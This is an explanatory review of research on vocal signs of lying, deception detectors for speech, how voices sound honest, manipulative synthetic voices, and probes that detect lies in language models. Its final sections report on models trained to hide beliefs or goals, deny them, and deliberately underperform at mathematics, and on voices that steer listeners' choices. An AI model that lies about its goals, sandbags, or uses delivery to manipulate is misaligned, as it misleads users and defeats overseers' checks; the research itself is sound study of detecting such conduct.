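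A difference of this size leaves the two groups almost completely overlapping. Suppose that pitch follows a bell curve of the same width for lies and for truths, and that the two are equally common. The best rule is then to call everything above the midpoint between the averages a lie, and the share of correct answers is

accuracy = Φ(*d*/2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its average. For pitch this gives Φ(0.134), or 55%. For response latency it gives 54%. If the two cues were independent, a listener who combined them perfectly would be right 56% of the time. A listener who knows the speaker's usual pitch may do better, because part of the variation is between people.

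Human listeners perform at about this level. In Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of 206 studies and nearly 24,500 judgements, people were right about 54% of the time. They usually heard the words as well as the voice, and often saw the speaker's face. Wright and colleagues put accuracy at roughly 65% for truths and 40% for lies, and attribute the gap to a bias towards believing people. That bias alone would produce most of the gap, because someone who called 62% of statements true at random would correctly judge about 62% of truths and 38% of lies.

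People may perform this poorly because they look for the wrong signs, such as a liar avoiding eye contact, or because the right signs are weak. The calculation for pitch supports the second explanation. In a separate analysis, Bond and DePaulo also found that the outcome depends more on how credible the liar is than on how perceptive the judge is. Spence and colleagues note that some professionals do better than 54%, particularly when they judge real cases with high stakes.

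### Lies in a board game

In many laboratory studies, participants lie on instruction and have little reason to do it well. For *Speech timing cues reveal deceptive speech in social deduction board games*, Zhang, McGettigan and Belyk (2022) recorded lies that people chose to tell. Fourteen members of a board-game group played *Secret Hitler* online. The game secretly assigns some players to a Fascist team, which has to win the others' trust, while the Liberal majority mostly benefits from honesty. Once the roles were revealed after a game, the researchers could tell which statements had been false. They compared 116 lies with 350 truths of four common types, such as "I'm a Liberal" or "I know she's Fascist".

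Compared with truthful statements, lies had about twice the odds of containing a silent pause and nearly three times the odds of containing an "um" or "uh". The silent pauses were also 76% longer in lies. Average pitch and its variability did not differ measurably.

Even the effect on "um" gives a listener little help in detecting lies. Only 5.9% of the truthful statements contained an "um", so tripling the odds means that roughly 15% of lies did. A listener who called a statement a lie only when it contained an "um" would miss about 85% of lies, and would classify about 55% of statements correctly if half were lies.

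The pitch result doesn't contradict the meta-analysis. Pitch fell by an estimated 2 Hz in lies, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 10 Hz to a rise of 6 Hz, so a rise of 5 Hz remains possible. The evidence on pauses is weaker than the small *p*-values suggest. One player told 32 of the 116 confirmed lies, and three told none. The statistical model allowed for differences in how much players pause in general, but not for differences in how much their pauses change when they lie. It also didn't account for the type of statement. A player who lists the tiles they drew has more to say, and so more chances to pause, than one who says "I'm a Liberal".

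### Why the cues change

Two theories predict different changes in a liar's voice. According to one, lying makes people anxious, which should tighten the muscles of the larynx and raise their pitch. According to the other, lying takes more mental effort, so liars should pause more and take longer to answer. Liars may also notice these signs and try to suppress them, and people have unusually good control over their pitch. Which effect is strongest depends on the circumstances.

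Liars speak more slowly than people telling the truth when they have had little time to plan, but faster when they have prepared. Spence and colleagues gave 19 Italian speakers no time to prepare false opinions. The speakers took longer to start and spoke more slowly when lying, but their average pitch didn't change. An earlier study of 31 male Italian students had found that their pitch was higher and more variable when they lied.

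The stakes of a lie probably matter too, although a laboratory can't easily reproduce the fear of a prison sentence. Researchers have often objected that lies told with an experimenter's permission carry no guilt or risk. Wright and colleagues cite an analysis of 11 studies, which found that permission affected only one cue, smiling. They add that most everyday lies are unplanned and matter little.

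The speaker matters as well. *Acoustic-Prosodic Indicators of Deception and Trust in Interview Dialogues* (Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg, 2018) analysed English-language interviews with 340 people, half of them native speakers of Mandarin. Each person answered 24 questions about their life and lied in a randomly chosen half. Across all speakers, false answers had a higher maximum pitch and maximum loudness than true ones, but not a higher average pitch. The rise in maximum pitch was significant for men and for Mandarin speakers, but not for women or native English speakers. Only Mandarin speakers talked more slowly when lying, perhaps because lying in a second language takes more effort. The study didn't test the groups directly against each other, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

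With over 7,000 answers, a study can detect very small effects. The test statistic for maximum pitch, the strongest cue, implies a difference of at most about 0.1 standard deviations. A listener using only that cue could judge 52% of answers correctly.

### Accuracy within one collection

Published accuracy figures for machine-learning systems are much higher. Levitan and colleagues trained a classifier on 384 measurements of pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality, and it labelled about 75% of answers correctly, compared with 56.75% for the interviewers in the same conversations.

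Reaching 75% would take about 25 independent cues, each as informative as pitch in the meta-analysis. The 384 measurements may contain that much information, but the result could also depend on having the same speakers in training and testing. The team split the data by answer, with 80% for training and the rest for testing, and doesn't report keeping speakers separate. Everyone lied half the time, so recognising a voice would not reveal the label. But the classifier could have learned how each person sounds when lying from that person's other answers. Those differences would be real signs of deception, but they would not help detect a stranger's lies.

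More recent systems usually combine sound with video. *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model for recognising emotion to list visual and vocal cues, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. The model scored 87.8% on a collection of 121 clips from real trials and between 61% and 73% on three other collections.

Seeing what the voice contributes requires separating systems by their input. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, trained an image-recognition network on spectrograms alone. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, trained separate classifiers on sound and on transcripts. The two studies have two collections in common, the trial clips and MU3D. In MU3D, 80 people describe somebody they know, truthfully or not.

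| Input | Trial clips | MU3D |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only (Guo and colleagues) | 75.8% | 56.5% |
| Sound only, through Whisper (Miah and colleagues) | 60.9–68.0% | 60.4–62.2% |
| Transcript only (Miah and colleagues) | 64.5–76.3% | 64.1–67.9% |
| Sound and video (DecepGPT) | 87.8% | 61.3% |

The teams divided the clips differently, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, no system did well on MU3D, where transcripts worked best.

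The classifiers in the second row are close to probes of a speech encoder. Miah and colleagues trained two kinds of network to separate lies from truths using the output of a small Whisper encoder's last layer. A score of 62% on MU3D's 320 clips is clearly above chance, so the encoder's output contains something related to lying. That could be the words rather than the tone of voice, because Whisper's last encoder layer also carries a lot of information about the words. The words alone were enough for scores of up to 68%, so a classifier that receives only sound could still get its whole score from what people said. The study also lacked the usual checks for a probe, such as testing an untrained copy of the encoder or comparing layers.

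Miah and colleagues also tested an audio language model, MERaLiON-AudioLLM, without training it on the task. It was right on 66.9% of the trial clips, but on MU3D it gave nearly every clip the same answer and scored 49.1%. On the trial clips, it may have used the speakers' words or information it had learned about the cases, some of which are famous, such as Jodi Arias's murder trial.

Meng, Sailor and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Audio-Visual Fusion Methods in Foundation Model-Based Deception Detection*, combined features from large pretrained audio and video models. Using all the layers of both kinds of model worked best, and combining sound and video outperformed either alone. They tested this on DOLOS, a collection of 1,675 game-show clips of 213 people that Guo, Selvaraj and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Audio-Visual Deception Detection*.

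### Accuracy on new collections

A detector is useful only if it works on people and places that were not in its training data. To check this, Guo, Yu and colleagues trained detectors on one collection and tested them on another. The table shows their results for spectrograms. Bag-of-Lies, the third collection, contains recordings of 35 people describing pictures in a laboratory.

| Trained on | Tested on trial clips | Tested on Bag-of-Lies | Tested on MU3D |
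|---|---|---|---|
| Trial clips | 75.8% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 50.5% | 55.7% | 50.6% |
| MU3D | 54.2% | 51.4% | 56.5% |

What the network learned from the trial clips did not help it with the other collections. Across all the pairs of collections that Guo and colleagues tested, including some with a fourth, the average score was 53.4% for spectrograms and 53.6% for a version of wav2vec.

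One exception was the wav2vec system trained on both laboratory collections, which scored between 64% and 69% on the trial clips, depending on the order of training. Guo and colleagues suggest that the laboratory recordings helped because they are cleaner. Laboratory and courtroom lies may also share a cue. However, all the runs used the same hundred or so clips, and no training combination did nearly as well on the laboratory collections.

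DecepGPT transfers better, with help from video. After training on two collections, it averaged 60.1% on a third, compared with 51.9% without the two modules that Huang and colleagues added to make it more robust. This test did not include the trial clips. DecepGPT also seems to have called too many clips lies on Bag-of-Lies, one of the collections in that average, where its accuracy was 59.6% and its F1 score was 72. If about half of the clips were lies, the model must have called roughly nine in ten a lie, including most of those from honest speakers.

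An unbalanced collection can make a weak detector look better than it is. Huang and colleagues also built T4-Deception from four countries' versions of the television show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three people claim to be the same person and two are lying. DecepGPT averaged 62.6% when trained and tested within each country, while always answering "lie" would score 66.7% on the whole collection.

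Open competitions have produced similar results. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 21 teams submitted systems for detecting deception across collections. The best three scored 62.4%, 60.4% and 58.9%. In the 2026 contest, described in *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the winner scored 71.4%. The second and third teams scored about 57%, with F1 scores of 8 and 11 out of 100, which suggests that their systems gave nearly every clip the same answer. The organisers had changed at least part of the test material, so the difference between the winning scores doesn't measure a year's progress. The scores also don't show how well systems can detect deception from the voice alone, because the 2026 winner also analysed faces and the runner-up used no sound.

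Text-based detectors have the same difficulty. For *UNIDECOR*, Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) combined English datasets ranging from hotel reviews to court testimony and found that models trained on some of them performed poorly on others.

### When most people are honest

Nearly all of these tests contain about as many lies as truths. Outside the laboratory, lies may be much rarer, and this changes what an accusation is worth. Suppose that 5% of statements are lies, and that a detector flags 60% of lies (its sensitivity) and passes 60% of truths (its specificity). In 1,000 statements, the results would be:

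| | Lies | Truths |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 380 |
| Passed | 20 | 570 |

Of the 410 statements the detector flags, only 30 (7%) are lies, although it classifies 60% of all statements correctly. A detector that flagged nothing would classify 95% correctly.

The same arithmetic applies to better detectors. If DecepGPT's result on the trial clips held everywhere, with sensitivity and specificity both at 87.8%, 27% of accusations would be correct. Both would have to reach 95% for half of the accusations to be correct.

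Collecting more statements from each person would help if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't. A naturally hesitant speaker may pause in every answer, so a detector that relies on pauses would keep misclassifying that person's true statements as lies.

### What a successful probe might be reading

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a layer of WavLM, and it separates lies from truths with 75% accuracy on new recordings. That would show that the layer contains information correlated with lying in those recordings, but the information might be about something other than lying.

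The 121 trial clips come from only 56 people. Some people appear in both truthful and deceptive clips, but if all of a defendant's clips are labelled "deceptive" and some are in the training set, a probe can predict the label of the others by recognising the voice. Speech encoders represent speakers well enough for this.

Verdicts determine the labels for the trial clips. A statement is labelled deceptive if the speaker was found guilty, and truthful if the speaker was acquitted or exonerated. Some truthful clips are statements by people the Innocence Project helped exonerate, and other clips come from television programmes about crime. If lies and truths tend to come from different programmes or courtrooms, a probe can tell them apart by the microphone or background noise. The labels may also be wrong, since courts make mistakes and a guilty person can say many true things.

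When people choose what to lie about, their lies and their honest statements may differ in topic. In Bag-of-Lies, each speaker decided which pictures to describe falsely, and some pictures may be easier to lie about than others.

A probe meant to detect lying might instead detect arousal, heard as tension in the voice. Suppose that 70% of liars and 50% of honest people sound tense in a laboratory. With equal numbers of each, a detector that flags every tense voice would be right 60% of the time. In a police interview, where perhaps 90% of both groups sound tense, its accuracy would drop to 50%, and it would flag 90% of honest people as liars.

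**Rehearsal.** An honest person asked about their job has usually described it before, whereas a liar may be making up the answer on the spot. A probe that detects hesitation would miss a practised liar and flag an honest witness who is trying to remember an event for the first time.

These shortcuts are possibilities that follow from how the collections were made, and they would explain why accuracy drops so sharply on new ones. They also suggest which controls a convincing study needs. Most are standard in experiments on hearing:

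1. Record the same people lying and telling the truth.
2. Have them use the same words for both, as in a matched-content contrast.
3. Include honest people who are under suspicion and liars who are at ease, so that tension doesn't reveal the answer.
4. Test the probe on speakers and settings that it was not trained on.
5. Compare the probe's score with its score after shuffling the labels within each speaker.

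Existing recordings allow some of these controls, but none of the collections below allows all of them.

| Collection | Same person lies and tells the truth | Words or topic | Setting | Measure of arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial clips | Sometimes | Not matched | Varies | None |
| Columbia interviews (used by Levitan and colleagues) | Yes, equally often | Same 24 questions | One sound booth | None |
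| MU3D | Yes, two clips of each | Liked and disliked people, balanced | Laboratory | Anxiety ratings |
| Bag-of-Lies | Varies, by choice | Speaker chooses when to lie | Laboratory | Pupil size and EEG |
| T4-Deception | No, one clip each | Same claimed identity | Television | None |
| Board game | Most players | Similar short statements | Players' homes | None |

The Columbia interviews are the best of these datasets for keeping a probe from relying on speaker, room or topic. Each person also gave three to four minutes of truthful speech, according to *Comparing approaches for mitigating intergroup variability in personality recognition* (2018), so researchers can compare an answer with the speaker's normal voice. But the participants prepared their false answers beforehand, so a probe might respond to rehearsal rather than lying. To test whether a probe is responding to anxiety, a researcher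 could match lies and truths in MU3D by anxiety rating and check whether the probe can still tell them apart. Pupil size in Bag-of-Lies could be used the same way, although pupils also widen with mental effort.

Researchers now have far more material for text. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) presents an archive of 41 collections with 387,995 statements. The archive labels participants so that the same person doesn't end up in both the training and the test data. It contains typed statements and transcripts but no sound. It could still provide a useful baseline, because a probe on speech should beat a classifier that uses only the transcript before anyone credits its score to the voice.

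The board game comes closest to a matched-content contrast. It assigns roles at random, so the same player may say "I'm a Liberal" truthfully one evening and falsely the next. With enough such pairs, a researcher could train a probe on some players and test it on others, then compare it with a simple rule based on the number and length of pauses. Shortening every pause to the same length would show whether the probe detects anything else. If its accuracy dropped to chance, the probe would have found nothing about lying beyond what the researcher could learn by timing the pauses.

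## What makes a voice sound honest, and can a model's use of such cues be measured?

People judge honesty by ear even though the vocal signs of lying are weak, so they may doubt a nervous witness who is telling the truth or believe a practised liar. Someone who wants to mislead a listener therefore only needs to sound honest, and the same is true of a synthetic voice that a company designs to persuade.

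### The sound of certainty

Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, used reverse correlation on human listeners to find out which features make a voice sound honest. They recorded a man and a woman saying two-syllable nonsense words such as "bazin" and "vagio", flattened the pitch, and gave every recording the same loudness and a length of 480 milliseconds. Software then varied pitch, loudness and speed at random within each word, typically by about one semitone in pitch or 1.7 decibels in loudness.

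Twenty French speakers took part, and 19 completed both sessions, which were a week apart. In each session they heard 880 pairs of sounds. Both sounds in a pair were the same word in the same voice, and differed only in the random changes. Listeners picked the sound that seemed more certain in one session, and the one in which the speaker seemed to be lying in the other. How trusting a listener is in general can affect a rating but not a forced choice, because even a very trusting listener has to pick one of the two.

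The calculation resembles the one for a simple receptive field, with a listener's choice in place of a unit's activity. Suppose that only pitch varies, at three points in the word, and that it is always one semitone above (+1) or below (−1) the speaker's average. A hypothetical listener hears four pairs:

| Pair | Sounded honest | Sounded like a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, +1, −1 | −1, +1, +1 |
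| 2 | +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, +1 |
| 3 | +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1 |
| 4 | +1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 |
| Average | +1, 0, −0.5 | −0.5, 0, +1 |

Subtracting the average for lies from the average for honest voices gives (1.5, 0, −1.5). The absolute values add up to 3, and dividing by this total puts all listeners on the same scale. The resulting profile is (0.5, 0, −0.5), which means this listener hears falling pitch as honest. The profile's values add up to zero, so raising the pitch of the whole word would not change how honest it sounds to this listener.

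Such an average can miss some preferences. A listener who distrusts any large pitch change, up or down, would have a flat profile, just as a unit that responds to any change can have a blank spectrotemporal receptive field. Goupil and colleagues therefore also measured how much each feature varied within a word.

The profiles for certainty and honesty were similar. Words sounded more certain and more honest when their pitch fell towards the end and they began loudly. Faster words sounded more certain, but the same effect for honesty narrowly missed significance. Uneven pitch or speed made a voice sound less reliable. Average pitch had no measurable effect on either judgement, although it is one of the few features that meta-analysis has linked to actual lying. When the team asked a later group of listeners directly, most associated a high voice with lying, so people evidently don't know which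 cues they use.

Listeners gave matching answers about the same pair in the two sessions 61.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Inconsistency within each session limited how high this figure could be. When a pair came up twice, listeners repeated their choice only 69.9% of the time for certainty and 66.3% for honesty. If the choices are coded as +1 and −1, an agreement rate *a* corresponds to a correlation of 2*a* − 1, which gives 0.228 between the tasks, 0.398 within the certainty task and 0.326 within the honesty task. Correcting the between-task correlation for the inconsistency gives 0.228/√(0.398 × 0.326), or about 0.63. This is a rough estimate from group averages, but it suggests that the two judgements overlap heavily without being identical. Goupil and colleagues found no significant difference in shape between the profiles, though 19 listeners could easily have been too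 few to reveal a moderate one.

### Suspicion, language and memory

Listeners can interpret the same sound differently depending on what they know about the speaker's motives. The team applied the profiles to nonsense words and asked new listeners to rate the words. They told 20 listeners that the speakers had been answering questions of varying difficulty. Seventeen of them rated words with the profiles for certainty or honesty as more certain, and none did the opposite.

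They told another 20 listeners that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight heard the hesitant delivery as a lie, but seven heard the confident delivery as one, presumably because they expected a bluffer to sound confident. The other five made no clear distinction. The profile therefore describes a first impression, which a suspicious listener may reverse.

Twenty-two English speakers and 21 Spanish speakers with no exposure to French rated the words' certainty much as the French speakers had, as did a mixed group of 12 that included speakers of Japanese and Mandarin. Goupil and colleagues think the hesitant delivery is a natural by-product of mental effort, not a learned convention. But the three main groups speak related European languages, so the evidence for a universal cue is limited. The team also didn't repeat the honesty task in other languages.

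The 40 French listeners had done a memory test before they learned that the study was about tone of voice. They heard six nonsense words, then saw three written words and had to pick the one they had heard. They remembered words with doubtful or lying profiles slightly better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Delivery therefore affects listeners even when it has nothing to do with their task. An unusual delivery may just attract attention, so this result doesn't show that the listeners judged the speaker to be dishonest.

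### Giving a model the same choice

An audio language model could do the same task. A researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Record one sentence, such as "You're coming tomorrow", flatten its pitch, and make thousands of versions with random changes in pitch, loudness and speed.
2. Play the model two versions at a time and ask which speaker sounds more honest.
3. Present each pair again in the opposite order and average the two answers.
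4. Average the versions according to the model's choices to get its profile.
5. Repeat the experiment with a question about certainty, and with other sentences and voices.
6. Play the same recordings to people and correlate their profile with the model's, allowing for how consistent each is.

Reversing the order matters because a model may favour a clip for being first or second. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested audio language models as safety judges of spoken dialogues and found that settings with better detection were often more sensitive to position.

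In an open model, the researcher can also read the probabilities of the answers "first" and "second". These show how strong the preference is, so each pair provides more information than the choice alone. A model also doesn't get tired, so the researcher can test it on more pairs. The correlation between the choices and the pitch difference at one point in the sentence has a standard error of about 1/√*n* for *n* pairs, which is 0.034 for the 880 pairs a person heard and 0.01 for 10,000 pairs.

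A commercial model might refuse to answer a question about a speaker's honesty. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for ungrounded inference, such as a question about how intelligent a speaker is.

A reliable profile would show that the model uses these cues to answer the question, because the changes to the sound are random and the words stay the same, but it wouldn't show that the model is more likely to believe a speaker who sounds honest. To test that, the researcher could have honest-sounding and dishonest-sounding voices make the same false claim and count how often the model accepts it from each.

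No one appears to have published a reverse-correlation study of perceived honesty in an audio language model. The closest work, *Mmm whatcha say?* (Tuttösí, Yeung and colleagues, 2024), used the method to study how people distinguish similar vowels, as in "pill" and "peel". To find a vowel halfway between the two, the researchers changed its resonances in steps of 10 Hz until Whisper gave both words nearly equal probability. People who then heard random versions of the English word chose "peel" 52% to 54% of the time, so Whisper's midpoint was close to theirs. It was farther from theirs for the French words "pull" and "poule", where listeners chose "poule" 64% to 70% of the time. The study shows how to read a forced choice from a speech model's probabilities, but it used Whisper only to help prepare the sounds. *I Know You're Listening* (Tuttösí, 2025) used such results to build a clearer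 synthetic voice for second-language listeners, and tested Whisper's transcription of it.

Other work suggests that models would respond to at least some of the cues. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, with speech at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times normal speed. Faster speech generally made models more likely to agree and less likely to accept a correction, though the effect was weak and varied between datasets. This fits the human profile, in which fast speech sounds certain. But fast speech is also harder to understand, and a model that misses some of the words may have less reason to disagree.

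*LALM-as-a-Judge* made the words unintelligible but kept their timing and loudness. Prosody still affected one model, MERaLiON, at least as strongly as before, while a measure of how well Audio Flamingo detected harm hardly changed. Each model may therefore need its own profile.

### Synthetic voices that steer choices

A model that speaks can use the same cues on its listener. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how synthetic female voices speaking Mandarin affect listeners' decisions. The 36 participants (average age 22.6) used a mock shopping site and a question-answering site that presented false information. A commercial speech engine produced five kinds of voice: authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain. The researchers compared a normal and an exaggerated version of each with a neutral voice.

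Some voices were meant to promote a particular option, others to persuade people to buy or believe something, and the rest to make people overlook something, such as being able to return a product. The largest effects were on which option people chose.

| Voice and setting | Chose promoted option, neutral voice | Chose promoted option, normal version |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative, shopping | 2.9% | 35.3% |
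| Authoritative, questions | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| Emotional, questions | 27.2% | 81.8% |
| Friendly, questions | 34.8% | 55.9% |

Exaggerating the authoritative voice raised the shopping figure further, to 61.7%, but made almost no difference for questions. The paper describes the rise from 2.9% to 61.7% as an increase of 2,027.6%. That percentage depends heavily on the low starting value, which would result from one choice out of 34. With two choices out of 34, the increase would have been about 950%. The rise of 59 percentage points is a better measure, and it is still very large.

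Attempts to persuade had smaller effects, and some backfired. On a seven-point scale, the emotional voice raised people's intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76. But in the question-answering task, the friendly voice lowered trust from 4.91 to 4.42 and the urgent one from 4.78 to 3.85. One participant found the friendly voice too casual for the subject.

Differences of this size call for caution in such a small study. Every condition started with a neutral voice, yet the average intention to buy at that point ranged from 2.88 to 3.50, a gap of 0.62 that is almost as large as the emotional voice's effect. The participants were also young and were recruited through personal contacts, so the results may not apply to older people or people unfamiliar with voice assistants.

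The study doesn't isolate prosody, because the speech engine's voices also differed in timbre. The authoritative voice had more noise relative to its regular vibration than the neutral one (a harmonics-to-noise ratio of 11.7 decibels, compared with 16.9). It was also slower, whereas listeners in Goupil and colleagues' study thought fast speech sounded certain. Sounding authoritative may therefore involve different cues from sounding sure of a single word. Reverse correlation on one synthetic voice could separate the contributions of pitch, speed and loudness.

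The voices worked even though participants correctly identified their type 76.1% of the time when asked afterwards. But people can recognise that a voice sounds authoritative without noticing its influence, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the manipulation often went undetected.

### Persuasion in developers' tests

Before releasing GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, OpenAI tested how well the model could change people's political opinions. The model's system card rated persuasion as borderline medium risk and the other three categories as low. Voice alone was low risk, while text just crossed the threshold for medium, according to Siasat's *Latest AI model poses ‘medium risk’ for political persuasion via text*. The AI's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human audio clips on opinions, and conversations with the AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with people.

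These percentages combine the effects of words and voice, so a weak argument in a persuasive voice could produce the same 78% as a strong argument in a dull one. Most of OpenAI's other tests of GPT-4o's spoken answers scored only the text, so a change in delivery alone could not affect the result.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice models that replaced this system in ChatGPT. Testers inside and outside OpenAI looked for problems including scams, manipulation and emotional reliance, with the safeguards around the model switched off. Such testing can find manipulative replies but doesn't estimate how much a voice shifts people's opinions.

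To measure the effect of delivery, a developer could produce one script in two styles, randomly assign each listener to one, and compare listeners' opinions before and after hearing it. If delivery shifted opinions by a tenth of a standard deviation, the study would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A company with millions of users could easily run a study of that size.

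### Probes for lies in text models

Persuasion tests measure the effect on the listener, but they don't show whether the model's internal activity contains evidence that it is misleading someone. Researchers have looked for such evidence in text models with deception probes trained on honest and dishonest answers.

Many of these probes use a follow-up question. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, for example, add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after the model's answer. They then fill in the reply for the model, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compute

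score = *p*(Yes) − *p*(No)

where *p* is the probe's estimate that the text contains a lie. If the original answer was a lie, "Yes" is a second lie and "No" is an honest admission, so the score should be high. If the answer was true, the score should be low. The subtraction removes anything about the conversation that affects both estimates equally.

Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect statements that the model believes are false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the fact appears earlier in the conversation, the model gives a different answer when nothing pushes it to lie, or the model's training required it to learn the fact. They don't try to detect an intention to deceive, or statements that are true but misleading.

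Establishing what a model believes is difficult. If researchers train a model to claim that the sky is green, it may come to believe this or may only repeat the phrase. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning. One model believed that its user was a woman. It used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente" when translating a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when the user asked directly.

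Detectors that worked on instructed lies did much worse on these trained-in lies. For two kinds of probe and a classifier based on the model's output probabilities, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and truths) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

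Lies that a model tells without being instructed to are also hard to detect. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector had an overall AUC of 0.94 on a small Llama model and 0.98 on a larger one. When the researchers separated instructed from spontaneous deception, the detector was almost perfect on instructed deception but barely distinguished spontaneous deception from the truth.

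Some probes even label lies as honest and honest statements as lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on one set of lies and tested them on four others. The table shows the AUC of their simplest probe in a late layer of Mistral Small, next to the score of a probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on.

| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same kind |
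|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer on a hazardous topic | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUC of 0.13 means the probe gave the lie a lower score than the truth in 87% of comparisons. The last column shows the model's activity did differ between lies and truths. But a probe trained on the same kind of lie may not be detecting lying. A model that denies hazardous knowledge is also refusing a request, so the probe could be separating refusals from answers.

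### What more training data changed

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results in October 2026 with about 153,000 varied training examples and probes that combine several layers and many words. They tested seven hidden behaviours from Cooney and colleagues' study and added one of their own. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models with a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics. They also detected false answers about politically sensitive subjects in Chinese models, with an AUC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model.

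These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because balanced accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the clearest cases, such as lies that a reader of the model's reasoning could recognise. Simply comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying in the follow-up worked about as well as the team's largest type of probe, a small transformer, with median AUCs across the eight behaviours of 0.913 and 0.908 respectively.

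A model's beliefs may also depend on the role it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials while wrongly flagging 2% of honest ones. When the instructions described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally and still denied having the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. The team suggests that the model doesn't believe it has the goal in that role. An auditor with a free account could therefore miss the goal.

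### Would a deception probe work on speech?

All of these studies used text models, and no one appears to have published a test of whether such a probe still works on a model that processes and generates speech. The probe might still work, because the language model inside an audio system usually starts out as a text model. But further training on sound could change how that model represents a lie, or shift all the probe's scores.

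A researcher could ask a model the same questions in writing and aloud, get honest and dishonest answers to both, and apply a text-trained probe without changing it. If the probe still ranked lies above truths but its accuracy fell, moving its threshold might be enough, as it was for the fake-speech detector SSL-AASIST. The researcher should also vary the caller's tone while the model answers honestly, to check whether the probe is responding to an agitated caller instead of a dishonest answer.

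Even a probe that passed this test would detect only statements that the model believes are false. Suppose a health assistant judges that a symptom has a 60% chance of being harmless, and says, "It's probably nothing to worry about." The words are consistent with its estimate, but if it says them in a quick, firm voice that falls in pitch at the end, the patient might think the chance is 95%. The probe would have nothing to detect, but the patient would still be too confident that the symptom is harmless.

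The profile of a certain-sounding voice can be used to measure how certain a model's replies sound. If *k* is the profile and *x* is the pitch contour of a reply, the reply's certainty score is *k* · *x*. With the toy profile, a falling contour of (+1, 0, −1) scores 1 and a rising one of (−1, 0, +1) scores −1. Researchers could compare these scores with how often the model's answers are correct. If answers that are right 60% of the time scored as high as those that are right 95% of the time, the voice would give the less reliable answers more confidence than their accuracy justifies. The test requires only recordings, so outsiders could run it on commercial products too.

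Goupil and colleagues' profile would need adapting for full sentences because it comes from isolated nonsense words lasting half a second. In a sentence, falling pitch also marks a statement, so a simple certainty score would be higher for statements than for questions, regardless of the speaker's confidence.

A high score wouldn't show that the delivery was chosen to reassure, because some synthetic voices sound confident all the time. A researcher could test this by having the model speak the same sentence under two instructions, one to inform a customer and the other to stop the customer from cancelling a subscription. If the delivery changed with the goal, the researcher could train a probe to find the activity behind the change. The probe would have to predict differences in delivery between replies given under the same instruction, since otherwise it could succeed by detecting which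 instruction the model had received. Removing the activity the probe found should make the voice more neutral without changing the words. No one appears to have tried this, so it is unknown whether a reassuring delivery can be read separately from the words.
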